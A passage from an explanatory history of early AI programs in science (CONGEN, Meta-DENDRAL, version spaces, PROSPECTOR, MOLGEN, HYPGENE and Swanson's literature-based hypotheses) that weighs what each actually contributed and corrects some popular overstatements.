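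The chemist first defined the five-membered ring with its oxygen as one large atom, and each C=C pair as another. These contained nine of the twelve carbons, so CONGEN had to arrange six pieces (the ring, two pairs and three single carbons) instead of thirteen separate atoms. It found 18 arrangements. It then expanded the ring into its separate atoms, which gave 29 arrangements because the ring can join its neighbours through different carbons. Expanding the C=C pairs gave 47 complete structures, after the program had discarded any that broke a constraint.

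A list of 47 structures still left the compound unidentified, and CONGEN seldom narrowed a list to one. The chemist could add constraints or look through the list for structures that were implausible for reasons nobody had written down. The chemist could also stop the program partway and ask for an estimate. If it had produced 200 structures and was 5% finished, the full list would contain about 4,000, so the chemist needed more data.

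A later version, GENOA, handled measurements that might describe overlapping parts of a molecule. For example, one measurement might show a CH2 group next to a C=O, and another a CH2 group next to a nitrogen. These could be the same CH2 or two different ones. With CONGEN, the chemist had to treat each possibility as a separate problem, while GENOA worked through all of them automatically. Another program, STEREO, listed the different spatial arrangements of the finished structures, including the mirror images that the early versions could not tell apart.

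### Who used it

Outside chemists could reach CONGEN over a network through SUMEX-AIM, a computing facility at Stanford funded by the US National Institutes of Health as a national resource for AI in medicine and biology. Setting up a problem took 2 to 20 minutes. The program worked well when it had eight to ten pieces to combine, and if the pieces were large, the whole molecule could have up to about 100 atoms.

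The problems came from several parts of chemistry:

- compounds in the body fluids of patients who might have inherited metabolic disorders
- terpenoids (natural compounds built from five-carbon units) and marine sterols
- insect hormones and defensive secretions
- products of reactions that rearrange a molecule's skeleton
- pesticide residues and substances with drug-like effects.

In most of these cases, a chemist had a compound and wanted its structure. In the marine sterol work, chemists also had CONGEN list the sterols that an organism could plausibly have made on the way to a known one, and they used the list to help identify unknowns. The program's output helped them decide what to look for, although people had chosen the question and the limits of the list.

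How much chemists used CONGEN is disputed. Lindsay and colleagues wrote in 1980 that chemists around the world had applied it to current research, with perhaps a few dozen applications in all. *Dendral and Meta-Dendral* reports that an attempt to trace its use found only about eight applications that cited it, and calls claims of widespread use "simply without foundation". Both figures could be right, since much of the collaboration was informal and a chemist may use a program without citing it. But even a few dozen is a small number for a tool that chemists could use over a network without its makers' supervision.

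### Rivals to published structures

CONGEN could also check chemists' published work. For one published structure, it found four others that met the stated constraints and were chemically plausible.

The DENDRAL group then looked informally at about a dozen papers. Given only each paper's constraints, the program often found alternatives to the published structure. Later experiments showed that the chemist's structure had been right in every case but one. In that case, the chemist looked at the program's alternatives and agreed that he had overlooked a few that might be correct.

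The program overturned the published result in only one case in twelve. The chemists were nearly always right, presumably because they knew things that they had left out of their papers. But their published arguments were often incomplete, because the stated evidence did not rule out the rival structures. Lindsay and colleagues suggested that routine checks before publication could make papers more reliable, if the computing was cheap enough.

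### What kind of contribution this was

CONGEN did analysis. The chemist chose the compound, ran the measurements, turned them into constraints and picked the final structure. With CONGEN's list, as with DENDRAL's, the chemist could be confident that no other structure fit the measurements, but only if the constraints were correct.

*Dendral and Meta-Dendral* argues that if the constraints leave several structures, picking the one whose predicted spectrum fits best is still a guess, and that chemists need X-ray crystallography or newer NMR methods to prove a structure.

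The essay also claims that CONGEN, GENOA and STEREO had "essentially no AI content". This is fair if AI means rules taken from experts. The mathematics of listing graphs made these programs useful to chemists, while the rules that impressed AI researchers were in other parts of DENDRAL. Feigenbaum's lesson that knowledge is power still applied to CONGEN, but most of the knowledge came from the user. The DENDRAL group advised builders of later systems that helping people solve problems is a more realistic goal than doing their jobs for them.

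Djerassi observed in 1980 that chemists who design ways of making molecules resisted computers because they feared becoming an appendage to a machine. They also needed only one workable route, not a complete list of routes. He thought chemists who determine structures would be more open to computers.

### Why it did not become a standard tool

In 1993 Lindsay and colleagues described DENDRAL's effect on the practice of organic chemistry as "quite limited". Probably few chemists had heard of the programs, and only a few laboratories had used the whole system. Stanford had licensed it to Molecular Design, which sold a version of GENOA, but nobody had developed that version for years, and DENDRAL no longer ran as a single package.

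Part of the trouble was that CONGEN helped with only a narrow range of problems. It made an important difference when it returned roughly a dozen to a hundred structures. If it returned only a handful, the chemist could probably have solved the problem alone, and a list of a thousand left the problem unsolved. Experts found ways to simplify larger problems by hand, and for routine work, such as identifying a poison, searching a library of known spectra was often enough.

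The authors added ten guesses about why chemists had not taken it up, including cost, the time it took to learn, not knowing it existed, and the attitude that "Machines can't think; that's my job". They admitted they did not know why chemists would not buy a guarantee of completeness.

*Dendral and Meta-Dendral* gives a simpler explanation, that chemists rarely have this problem. A graduate student in a natural products laboratory spends most of the time isolating compounds and finding that they are already known. The student finds three or four new ones a year, and working out their structures is the only "fun" part of the job, so the student is unlikely to give it to a computer. Biochemistry usually narrows the possible skeletons anyway. Chemists more often need to know what sort of pollutant is in a sample, and a rough class is enough for that.

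This explanation would hold even if the program had been free, famous and easy to use, and it fits what happened to DENDRAL's parts. Companies did adopt its methods for matching pieces of molecules, which chemists have to do all the time, for example when they search a drug firm's library for every compound that contains an active group.

### Structure elucidation since DENDRAL

Other groups took up the idea of listing every structure that fits the data, and the field is now called computer-assisted structure elucidation. Japanese and American teams built the programs CHEMICS and ASSEMBLE in the 1970s and early 1980s. Later systems rely mostly on NMR, including experiments that show which hydrogens and carbons lie within a few bonds of each other. DENDRAL's critic expected chemists to use this kind of evidence instead of a program, but it also provides excellent constraints for a program.

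Listing every possible structure still takes a lot of computation. One NMR-based program, LUCY, became too slow for practical use above about 30 atoms, not counting hydrogen. Its successor, SENECA, starts from a random structure and keeps altering it to better match the data, so it can handle larger molecules but cannot guarantee that it has considered every possible structure. MOLGEN, written by a group of mathematicians, still guarantees a complete list and became much faster by not building and storing partial structures. One version accepts mass spectra.

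Interest in structure generators has grown again with metabolomics, the study of the small molecules in living things, where many compounds are unknown. Some newer generators are neural networks that learn from known molecules to propose plausible structures. They can do this without listing every possible structure, but a chemist then needs some other way to show that no other structure fits.

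## Did Meta-DENDRAL discover new chemistry?

DENDRAL needed a separate set of rules for each family of compounds. A chemist who knew both the family and the program took a few weeks to a few months to supply them. In 1971 the DENDRAL group described its plan for Meta-DENDRAL, a program that would find these rules itself from the spectra of known molecules.

Buchanan and colleagues explained why they stayed with mass spectrometry. They already had a notation for molecules, experts on the team, and routines for breaking molecules apart in the computer. DENDRAL also contained a good theory of the subject, so they knew what a correct answer would look like. And the science was young enough that a program might add to it.

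### Finding possible causes for each peak

The user gives the program's first stage, INTSUM (interpretation and summary), the skeleton that the molecules share. INTSUM then takes one spectrum at a time and looks for breaks in the molecule that could have produced each peak. For the ketoandrostanes, the skeleton is androstane, which has nineteen carbons, seventeen in four joined rings and two in methyl groups attached to the rings. In a ketoandrostane, one or more of the CH2 groups in the rings is replaced by a C=O.

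A molecule with b bonds has 2^b − 1 combinations of bonds that could break. Androstane has 22 bonds between carbons, which gives 4,194,303 combinations. DENDRAL's earliest work, on amino acids, had assumed that any bond could break, and its makers called this the zero-order theory. INTSUM used a stricter version, the half-order theory, with limits that the user could adjust. Lindsay and colleagues give the limits for the ketoandrostanes:

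- at most two bonds break, in a single step
- the two bonds are never at the same atom
- double and triple bonds do not break
- the charged piece has at least two carbons
- at most two hydrogens move into or out of the charged piece.

These limits left 36 processes, each consisting of the bonds that break and the piece that keeps the charge.

Androstan-3-one, for example, has its C=O at carbon 3, in the first ring, and its spectrum has peaks at 202 and 203. One of the 36 processes cuts that ring between carbons 1 and 10 and between carbons 4 and 5, so carbons 1 to 4 come off with the C=O. The remaining piece, C15H24, has a mass of 204. Its mass is 203 if it also loses one hydrogen and 202 if it loses two, so INTSUM listed this process as an explanation of both peaks.

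Some peaks had more than one explanation, and INTSUM kept all the explanations. The peak at 217 could come from the loss of carbons 1 to 3 or of carbons 2 to 4, because either loss leaves sixteen carbons and no oxygen. The peak at 259 could come from the loss of either methyl group.

The program explained peaks that made up 46.3% of this molecule's total ion current, which is the sum of the heights of all the peaks. Unexplained peaks made up 32.5%, and the program had set the rest aside beforehand as minor. A chemist who wanted to explain more could loosen the limits and run the program again.

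Here, a break counts as an explanation if it leaves a piece with the right atoms. Buchanan and colleagues showed how this test can mislead with the small ketone CH3–CO–CH2–CH2–CH3, which has a peak at 15, the mass of a CH3 group. The obvious explanation is that the CH3 next to the C=O breaks off. Chemists reject this because the positive charge starts out on the C=O, so the CH3 would have no charge and the instrument would not record it. They think the molecule first breaks on the other side of the C=O, and the CH3–CO piece then loses its CO, leaving the charge on the CH3. The 1971 version could generate both explanations. But as Buchanan and colleagues described it, the program preferred the one with fewer steps, so it would have chosen the one that chemists reject.

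### From particular breaks to general rules

INTSUM's results apply to numbered bonds in one skeleton. The next stage, RULEGEN (rule generation), looks for what the surroundings of those bonds have in common. It starts from the breaks that INTSUM has matched to a peak, of which there are at most 36 × 13 = 468 for the thirteen spectra in one ketoandrostane set. RULEGEN considers only rules that have some evidence, which saves a great deal of searching.

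Meta-DENDRAL describes each atom near a break by three features: the type of atom, the number of non-hydrogen neighbours, and the number of double bonds. An asterisk in its rules marks the bond that breaks, with the charged piece on the left. The search begins with the most general rule, `X*X`, under which any bond can break. It then adds one feature at a time, either at the break or further out.

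Propylamine, CH3–CH2–CH2–NH2, is small enough to work through by hand. It has three bonds between non-hydrogen atoms, and when one breaks, either piece could keep the charge, so `X*X` allows six charged pieces.

| Description of the break | Charged pieces of propylamine that fit |
|---|---|
| any bond | 6 |
| the atom at the broken end of the charged piece has two neighbours | 4 |
| that atom is also next to a nitrogen in the charged piece | 1 |

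The remaining piece, CH2NH2, has a mass of 30 and produces the tall peak at 30 in the chemists' rule for DENDRAL. In RULEGEN's notation, the rule is `N–X*X`, with the condition that the middle atom has two neighbours.

Adding features makes any rule more accurate on the cases it still covers, and a search with no brakes would end with a separate rule for every molecule. RULEGEN therefore keeps a more specific rule only if it passes three tests:

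1. It accounts for fewer peaks per molecule than the rule it came from.
2. It accounts for peaks in at least half of all the molecules.
3. It covers as many molecules as the rule it came from, unless that rule was too general. A rule is too general if it accounts for more than two peaks in any one molecule, or for more than 1.5 per molecule on average.

The last test allows a refined rule to cover fewer molecules than its parent only if the parent explained too much. RULEGEN stops refining a rule when the rule accounts for one peak per molecule, or when no refinement passes the tests.

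For the ketoandrostanes with one C=O, the search produced twelve rules. None of them specified the type of any atom, which makes sense because nearly all the non-hydrogen atoms in these molecules are carbon. The rules used the numbers of neighbours and double bonds instead.

### Checking the rules against failures

RULEGEN counts only successes. Checking every candidate for false predictions would have taken too much computing, so the team left this to the last stage, RULEMOD (rule modification), when few rules remained. RULEMOD gives each rule a score:

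Score = I × (P + U − 2N).

P is the number of times the rule applies and the spectrum has a matching peak. U is the number of those matches that no other rule explains. N is the number of times the rule applies but the peak is missing, and I is the average height of the matching peaks. A peak that only one rule explains therefore adds two to that rule's total, and a missing peak subtracts two.

One of the rules that came through, written `X*CH3`, is that a methyl group breaks off and leaves the charge on the rest of the molecule, with no hydrogens moving. Each of the thirteen molecules has two methyl groups, so the rule applies 26 times and P is 26. No other rule explains these peaks, so U is also 26, and the peak is never missing, so N is 0. The peak averages 3.25% of the total ion current, but each one counts for two methyl groups, so I is half that, 1.625. The score is 1.625 × (26 + 26)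 = 84.5.

This rule covers both methyl groups, so it no longer matters that INTSUM could not determine which one had left. Another rule failed three times but still scored 135.3 because it explained much taller peaks.

RULEMOD picks the rule with the highest score, sets aside the peaks it explains, and rescores the other rules on the remaining peaks. It then merges overlapping rules into one broader rule if this creates no new false predictions. It adds features to a rule if this removes false predictions without losing correct ones, and drops features if this creates no new false predictions. In the propylamine case, dropping the condition about two neighbours would extend the rule to amines with a branch at that carbon. Finally, the program repeats the selection. RULEMOD typically reduced 25 to 100 rules to between 8 and 12.

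Once someone had collected the spectra, setting up a run took less than an hour, but interpreting the output and adjusting the settings could take weeks.

### Known rules first, then new ones

The team first tested the program on two families of compounds whose rules chemists already knew, then applied it to a new one. Buchanan, Smith and colleagues (1976) published the new rules in *Automatic Rule Formation in Mass Spectrometry by Means of the Meta-DENDRAL Program*, in the *Journal of the American Chemical Society*. Lindsay and colleagues summarise the results.

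| Compounds | Spectra | Rules | Share of total ion current explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| amines without rings | 11 | 5 | 84% |
| estrogens | 10 | 8 | over 40% |
| ketoandrostanes with one C=O | 13 | 8 | 42% |
| ketoandrostanes with two | 9 | 8 | 33% |
| ketoandrostanes with three | 8 | 10 | 60% |

Chemists already knew the five amine rules. Five of the eight estrogen rules matched the ones in the literature, which chemists had given to the estrogen planner but not to Meta-DENDRAL. The other three described breaks through the middle rings that the team thought plausible. Because the program had rediscovered known rules, the team had some reason to believe what it found next.

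Androstane has eleven ring carbons that can carry a C=O group, so ignoring differences of shape, there are 11 ketoandrostanes with one C=O group, 55 with two and 165 with three. The thirteen spectra in the first set came from ten of the 11 molecules with one C=O group, two variants that differed only in shape, and plain androstane. The other sets covered only nine of the 55 molecules with two groups and eight of the 165 with three.

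The share of ion current measures how well the rules fit data the program has already used. The team also tested whether the rules could identify a molecule from its spectrum. For each observed spectrum, a program predicted the spectra of every possible ketoandrostane of that type and ranked the compounds by how well their predicted spectra matched the observed one.

The rules did badly on molecules with one C=O. They ranked the right structure first when the C=O was at carbon 7 or 11, but anywhere from second place to last place for the others. For molecules with two, the right structure came first for three of the nine, and its average place was between fifth and sixth out of 55. For molecules with three, it never came first, but its average place was between seventh and eighth out of 165. Chance would have put it near the middle of each list. The program seems to have learned its rules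 from these same spectra, so even these results probably overstate how well the rules work.

Lindsay and colleagues thought the rules for molecules with one C=O were weak because they seldom mentioned the C=O and often predicted the same peaks for every molecule. Rules written for a single family of molecules can do far better. Chemists working partly from INTSUM's results wrote rules by hand for a group of antibiotics with large rings. For one of these, methynolide, the half-order theory had left 28 of 105 candidates tied, but the chemists' rules left only the right one.

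### Was it the first discovery by a program?

AI researchers have often described the 1976 paper as the first case of a major journal publishing scientific knowledge found by a program. The journal was a major one, and the rules were new to chemistry.

Whether Meta-DENDRAL's rules were the first scientific knowledge from a program to be published in a journal depends on what counts as knowledge. The same journal had published counts of possible isomers from the DENDRAL generator in 1969, and results from the estrogen planner in 1972. If an isomer count or the structure of one sample is enough, earlier programs in the DENDRAL project came first. The claim is much stronger, and may well be right, if knowledge means a general rule about nature that a program inferred from measurements.

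The rules were a modest discovery. They covered one small family of steroids, and the weak rankings limited their use for identifying unknown samples. The program's makers left the chemical details out of their 1980 book as technical matters of interest mainly to chemists. But chemists often publish descriptive results of this size, and these are accepted as findings.

People did most of the work around the search. They chose the ketoandrostanes, recorded the spectra, and established the structures of the molecules. They gave INTSUM its skeleton and limits, chose the three features that RULEGEN could use, and wrote the scoring formula. The program worked out which combinations of those features went with which breaks, which nobody had known. The eight printed rules for the first set were the program's final selection, so the team does not seem to have picked its favourites from a longer list.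 The team did decide when the settings were good enough to stop adjusting them.

The human researchers got the credit. Stanford's archive copy of the paper by Buchanan and colleagues lists Buchanan as creator and six others, including Djerassi, Feigenbaum and Lederberg, as contributors. The program appears only in the title, after "by means of", as a chemist might credit an instrument.

### The team's levels of inference

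In 1971 the group had already described how it thought the two programs were related. The comparison is slightly reworded from Buchanan and colleagues.

| | Heuristic DENDRAL | Meta-DENDRAL |
|---|---|---|
| Input | the spectrum of one molecule of unknown structure | many spectra, with the known structures of their molecules |
| Output | a structure inferred from the data | a set of rules about breaks and rearrangements, forming part of the theory of mass spectrometry |
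| Example | uses rules about breaks next to a particular group | finds and checks such rules among the possible patterns of breakage, with a fixed set of concepts, and "does not invent new primitives" |

The group thought there were levels above Meta-DENDRAL. People had chosen its representation of molecules and its list of basic processes in advance, and these were concepts that "a higher level program should be expected to discover". Such a program would also propose new theoretical entities, which Meta-DENDRAL could not do.

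The primary terms of Meta-DENDRAL's theory were atoms and bonds, as in a ball-and-stick model. The group noted that chemists could also state a theory in terms of electron density, meaning how a molecule's electrons are spread out. Meta-DENDRAL could find that bonds near a C=O tend to break, but not that they break because of where the electrons are, since it had no way to represent electron density.

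The results show how fixed concepts limited Meta-DENDRAL. For the ketoandrostanes with one C=O, the final rules explained 42% of the total ion current, which was 74% of what INTSUM had explained. INTSUM had therefore explained about 57%, and no rule built from its output could explain the rest. Some of the rest was minor peaks. A chemist could have explained more of it by loosening the program's limits, but the program could not determine that its limits were the problem.

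The finished program also did less than its makers had planned. In 1971 they intended it to fit new rules into the existing theory of mass spectrometry, and to change one or the other if they conflicted. None of RULEMOD's steps does this. RULEMOD makes the rules for one family consistent with each other and with that family's spectra. Lindsay and colleagues wrote in 1980 that they had made no more than "a scratch" on the problem of induction, though they thought it an interesting one.

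### Tom Mitchell's version spaces

Tom Mitchell, a member of the project, turned the ordering of rules from general to specific into a learning method. RULEGEN and RULEMOD worked on a whole set of spectra at once, and RULEGEN could miss rules because its search was coarse. Mitchell's method, which he called version spaces, keeps track of every rule consistent with the examples so far and updates this set with each new example. The set can be enormous, so the program stores only the most specific and most general rules in it, and any rule between them also belongs to the set.

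Suppose a rule about amines can use two features of the carbon at the break: whether the next atom along is nitrogen or carbon, and how many neighbours the carbon has. Three examples are then enough to determine the rule.

| Example | Most specific rule still possible | Most general rule still possible |
|---|---|---|
| next to nitrogen, two neighbours: breaks | next to nitrogen, two neighbours | any bond breaks |
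| next to carbon, two neighbours: does not break | next to nitrogen, two neighbours | next to nitrogen |
| next to nitrogen, three neighbours: breaks | next to nitrogen | next to nitrogen |

When a bond breaks, the program can only widen the specific edge, and when a bond holds, it can only narrow the general one. When the edges meet, one rule is left, and the program can detect that it has finished. It doesn't miss any consistent rule or have to go back over earlier examples.

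This makes the basic method less tolerant of missing peaks than RULEMOD. RULEMOD deducts two points from a rule's score for a missing peak, but a version space eliminates the rule permanently, and mass spectra often lack expected peaks. People also supply the method's vocabulary, as they did for Meta-DENDRAL. If the available features cannot distinguish the bonds that break from the ones that hold, the edges cross and no rule remains. If the data are sound, that result shows the concepts are inadequate, but the method cannot supply better ones.

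## What did early systems in geology, molecular biology and medicine contribute?

DENDRAL could list every possible molecule and use a spectrum to rule out most of them. Geologists looking for ore and doctors treating patients can seldom list every possibility or rule out most of them. A geologist cannot see the rock under a hillside, every drill hole costs money, and most signs of ore also turn up in places that have none. Researchers who wrote programs for such problems needed other ways to get from evidence to an answer.

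### Weighing evidence by odds

PROSPECTOR was a program for judging whether a site might hold an ore deposit. SRI International, a research institute in California, developed it from the mid-1970s until 1983, mainly for geologists in the early stages of investigating a place to drill. Specialists supplied a model for each type of deposit, written as a network of rules. Some rules led from observable features, such as a mineral or a fault, to intermediate conclusions, and others led from those conclusions to the hypothesis that the site held a deposit of that type.

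Few of these rules are certain, so the program needed a way to combine weak evidence. Duda, Hart and Nilsson (1976), in *Subjective Bayesian Methods For Rule-Based Inference Systems*, proposed a method that uses odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. A 1% chance is odds of 1 to 99. Each piece of evidence changes the odds by multiplication:

new odds = likelihood ratio × old odds.

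The likelihood ratio is how often the evidence occurs where the hypothesis is true, divided by how often it occurs where the hypothesis is false. In an invented example, one in a hundred sites of a certain kind holds a molybdenum deposit, and a geologist looks for two signs.

| Sign | Sites with a deposit that have it | Sites without one that have it | Ratio if present | Ratio if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
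| molybdenum mineral in thin quartz veins | 60% | 2% | 30 | 0.41 |
| rock altered by hot water | 80% | 20% | 4 | 0.25 |

Finding the veins multiplies the odds by 30, from 1/99 to 30/99, a probability of 23%. Finding altered rock as well multiplies the odds by 4, to 120/99, or 55%. If the rock is unaltered, the odds fall from 30/99 to 7.5/99, or 7%. The starting odds matter as much as the evidence. If only one site in a thousand held a deposit, the same two signs would bring the probability to 11%.

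PROSPECTOR let the geologist answer with a degree of certainty instead of a yes or no. McCammon's *Numerical Mineral Deposit Models* describes a scale from +5 (a sign is certainly present) through 0 ("don't know") to −5 (it is certainly absent). The program adjusted the strength of its rules to match the answer.

Nobody had counted enough sites to fill in a table like this one for real deposits. Duda and colleagues accepted that without adequate samples the numbers had to come from experts' judgement, so their exact arithmetic relied on subjective estimates.

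Multiplying the ratios is also correct only if the signs are independent, both where the hypothesis is true and where it is false (Heckerman, 2013, *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods*). Geology often breaks this condition, since the hot water that leaves molybdenum in the veins may also alter the rock around them. Suppose that among barren sites with veins, 80% also have altered rock, the same share as among sites with a deposit. The altered rock then adds no information, and the right answer stays at 23% instead of rising to 55%. PROSPECTOR's builders could reduce the problem by joining related signs with "and" or "or" before multiplying, but they had to notice the relation themselves.

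Heckerman's comparison used Pathfinder, an expert system for diagnosing diseases of the lymph nodes, because doctors face the same problem of combining uncertain signs. MYCIN, the Stanford program for treating infections, combined them using scores called certainty factors. In a study published in 1979, eight specialists judged treatments for ten meningitis patients without knowing where each one came from. They accepted 65% of MYCIN's treatments and between 42.5% and 62.5% of those proposed by each of five members of Stanford's medical faculty. MYCIN chose well among known infections and known drugs, which is analysis. It never went into routine use on patients.

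### The molybdenum at Mount Tolman

PROSPECTOR is best known for a prediction about Mount Tolman, on the Colville Reservation in Washington State. SRI's web entry for *PROSPECTOR*, the 1978 paper that introduced the program, credits it with predicting "a hitherto unknown molybdenum deposit". Popular accounts often add that the deposit was worth $100 million.

People had known about the deposit for decades. Western Mining History's *Mount Tolman*, a copy of the US Geological Survey's record, dates its discovery to 1912. The Bear Creek Mining Company leased the property in 1964, and by 1976 it had drilled 45,000 feet and dug a 650-foot tunnel. AMAX took over in 1978 and drilled another 386,827 feet in about two years. It had signed a mining lease with the tribal government by mid-June 1980, according to the Multinational Monitor (1980). The Christian Science Monitor reported the deal in October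 1981 in *Northwest Indian tribe strikes historic deal for mining its mountain*. The paper about PROSPECTOR's prediction appeared in *Science* in September 1982.

That paper, by Campbell, Hollister, Duda and Hart, makes a narrower claim than the popular story, which is that PROSPECTOR predicted where more ore lay in a deposit that people had already found. The team gave the program geological, geophysical and geochemical data from the exploration that had ended by 1978. PROSPECTOR used a model of this type of deposit to identify the parts of the area likely to hold ore. The team then compared the result with AMAX's drilling, which had found ore largely where the program indicated, including in places that the earlier explorers had not tested.

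This was still a good result, since the program got much of the answer from data that a company had collected before the main drilling. But AMAX began drilling in August 1978, four years before the paper came out, and the Geological Survey's long account of how companies explored the site does not mention PROSPECTOR. Publishing the map before anyone drilled would have been a stronger test.

The drilling outlined 2.4 billion tons of ore averaging 0.093% molybdenum sulfide, which made it the third or fourth largest molybdenum deposit in the world. AMAX gave up its lease in 1982, either because it disagreed with the tribes over when to start mining (according to the Geological Survey's record) or because the price of molybdenum fell (according to ICT News). Nobody had mined the molybdenum by March 2006, when tribal members were due to vote on lifting a ban on mining at a mountain that many of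 them hold sacred. The $100 million is therefore at best the value of unmined metal.

The team also tried the program on deposits that companies had already mapped. In *Can Computer Models Aid Exploration*, Hollister (1983) reports that the program, using only surface data, picked out the part of the Island Copper deposit in British Columbia with the richest ore, and that it did the same at every other deposit tested. Such tests show that the models fit known deposits of a familiar type. A company would most want to know how often the program would send it to drill barren ground, and these tests cannot show that.

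The US Geological Survey later built a successor, Prospector II, which scored each type of deposit by adding points for signs that were present and subtracting points for signs that were absent. McCammon compared it with a panel of eight geologists who had classified 124 deposits in Alaska. The program's top choice matched the panel's for 103 of them, and the panel's choice came second or third for another 15. These results measure agreement with experts, who may be wrong.

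In one of McCammon's examples, a granite in the White Mountains of Alaska scored 1,055 points out of a possible 2,930 for one type of tin deposit, and the next best type scored 637. McCammon concluded that the area was not a likely prospect, but that any deposit there would most likely be of the tin type. The program ranked the types on its list well, but the ranking could not show whether there was any ore. According to *Prospector II* (1994), the program's purpose had shifted by the late 1980s from finding hidden deposits towards assessing the resources of whole regions.

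### Planning a cloning experiment

PROSPECTOR could help a geologist decide where to drill, but the drilling itself needed no planning by the program. In molecular biology the design of the experiment is often the hard part. MOLGEN, a Stanford project that Lederberg and Feigenbaum helped to start in the mid-1970s, tried to automate it. (The structure generator MOLGEN, which chemists use, is an unrelated program with the same name.)

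Mark Stefik's version of MOLGEN planned gene-cloning experiments. His main example was getting bacteria to carry the rat insulin gene. Biologists do this by joining the gene to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria can take up and copy. Only some of the bacteria take up the plasmid, so biologists kill the rest with an antibiotic and grow the survivors.

Each step limits the others. The antibiotic has to kill ordinary bacteria of the chosen strain, and the plasmid has to carry a gene that protects against that antibiotic. The enzyme that cuts the plasmid open must not cut through the protective gene, and the strain has to be able to copy the plasmid. A program that chose an antibiotic first and then worked forwards would often have to start again.

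Stefik's MOLGEN program began with an outline made of four general operations: merging things, amplifying them, making them react, and sorting them. As it filled in the outline, it recorded each requirement as a constraint, such as "an antibiotic that this plasmid resists". It chose a specific enzyme, strain or drug only when the constraints had reduced the options far enough. Stefik called this constraint posting. It resembles DENDRAL's planning stage, except that MOLGEN's constraints came from other parts of its own plan instead of from a spectrum.

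Peter Friedland, who worked on the same project, observed that biologists usually design an experiment by adapting an outline that has worked for a similar purpose. His program stored a library of these outlines, which he called skeletal plans, and filled in each step with a technique suited to the sample. For example, an outline for reading a stretch of DNA might be to label one end, cut the strands at known letters, sort the pieces by length and read off the order. Friedland's approach needs less search than Stefik's, but it only helps with experiments similar to those in the library.

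Neither program did any laboratory work or chose its own goal. Biologists cloned the rat insulin gene in 1977, before Stefik's program planned the experiment, so the program's main example was a rediscovery. A plan also works or fails, rather than being true or false as a hypothesis is, and whatever the biologist learns comes from carrying it out.

*Seeds of AI* (1980), a booklet about the programs that ran on the SUMEX-AIM computers, described most expert programs of the time as "still immature". As with DENDRAL, the most widely used parts of MOLGEN did routine work. Many biologists used its DNA sequence software over the SUMEX-AIM network, and IntelliGenetics, a company that Feigenbaum and Friedland helped to found in 1980, then sold it.

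### Changing a theory to fit a surprise

When an experiment gives a result that the accepted theory does not predict, a scientist has to decide what to change. DENDRAL's makers hoped in 1971 that Meta-DENDRAL would do this, but the finished program never did. Peter Karp took up the problem in his Stanford doctoral work, completed in 1989.

Karp studied how Charles Yanofsky's laboratory at Stanford discovered the way the bacterium *E. coli* controls its genes for making tryptophan, an amino acid. In the early model, when the cell has enough tryptophan, a protein called the repressor attaches to the DNA in front of the genes and stops an enzyme from copying them into RNA. In the 1970s the laboratory deleted a stretch of DNA between the repressor's site and the first gene. The deletion increased RNA output several-fold, even in bacteria with no working repressor, which the model did not explain.

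Karp wrote one program, GENSIM, that predicted the outcome of an experiment from a description of the starting materials and the known reactions. A second program, HYPGENE, took a prediction that did not match the measurement and worked backwards from the difference. In the tryptophan case, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. There is more RNA than predicted, so the cell either makes more of it or destroys less.
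2. If it makes more, then either the enzyme starts copying more often, or fewer copies stop before they reach the genes.
3. Each of these suggests a change, which may be to the list of reactions or to the assumptions about what was in the sample.

The biologists concluded that the deleted DNA contains a site where copying often stops early, and they named the mechanism attenuation. Karp reported that, on the problems he gave it, HYPGENE found most of the solutions the biologists had found.

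Working backwards from the error saves a great deal of effort, because the program considers only changes that could remove the error. A program that tried every possible change to the theory would spend most of its time on irrelevant ones. But several changes can remove the same error, and HYPGENE could not run an experiment to choose between them.

Karp also knew the outcome of the historical research when he defined the objects and processes that HYPGENE could use. He carefully reconstructed the state of knowledge at each point, but a vocabulary that includes an enzyme stopping partway makes attenuation much easier to propose. HYPGENE could change a theory, but like Meta-DENDRAL it depended on concepts that people supplied.

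### Two sets of papers that nobody had read together

Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, looked for hypotheses in published research. If one set of papers shows that A affects B, and another shows that B affects C, then A may affect C. If the people who write about A never read about C, this connection may have gone unnoticed. Swanson called such connections "undiscovered public knowledge".

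His 1986 example concerned Raynaud's syndrome, in which the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes close up in the cold. He read papers on patients with the condition and separate papers on how eating fish oil affects people.

| Reported in Raynaud's patients | Reported effect of fish oil |
|---|---|
| blood that is thicker than normal | makes blood less thick |
| platelets, the cells that form clots, that clump too easily | makes platelets clump less |
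| vessels that narrow too readily | makes vessels narrow less readily |

Swanson proposed that fish oil might help these patients. Database searches found no paper that had made the connection.

The steps are plausible, but they do not prove that fish oil would help patients. Thick blood might be a result of the condition rather than a cause, in which case thinning it would not help the patients' fingers. Fish oil might affect healthy volunteers but not patients, or its effect might be too small to matter. Swanson presented the link as a hypothesis that deserved a trial.

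In 1988 he published a second example, on magnesium and migraine, with eleven separate connections. For instance, magnesium blocks some of the effects of calcium on blood vessels, as do several drugs that doctors used to prevent migraine. The link was less novel than the one for fish oil, because the physiologist Burton Altura had already suggested in 1985 that magnesium's effect on calcium might help against migraine, and a few doctors had tried magnesium as a treatment. Swanson's title accurately called the connections "neglected".

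### Did the proposals hold up?

Doctors have tested both proposals on patients.

| Proposal | Trial | Result |
|---|---|---|
| fish oil for Raynaud's | DiGiacomo and colleagues, 1989: 32 patients took fish oil or olive oil | patients with the primary form (no underlying disease) lasted longer in the cold, about 47 minutes against 31 before treatment; the others did not benefit |
| magnesium for migraine | Peikert and colleagues, 1996: 81 patients took magnesium or a placebo for twelve weeks | attacks fell by 42% with magnesium and 16% with the placebo |
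| magnesium for migraine | Pfaffenrath and colleagues, 1996: 69 patients took magnesium or a placebo | about 29% improved in each group, and the researchers stopped early |

The evidence for fish oil is weak. The trial included only about twenty patients with primary Raynaud's, and patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease did not benefit. The proposal passed a test it could have failed, but one small trial is not enough to establish fish oil as a treatment.

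There is more evidence for magnesium, but it is also more mixed. The two trials from 1996 may have disagreed partly because they used different magnesium compounds and the one that found no benefit used a lower dose. The American Academy of Neurology reviewed the trials in 2012 and rated magnesium "probably effective" for preventing migraine. Others had suggested the treatment before Swanson, so these trials would probably have happened without him. He deserves credit for gathering many separate reasons to expect that they would succeed.

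Both proposals therefore did fairly well, but two successes are weak evidence of how often the method works. Swanson himself chose cases that already looked promising to someone who had read both sets of papers. To learn the success rate, someone would have to write down a large number of proposals in advance and test them all, including the unpromising ones.

### From reading to software

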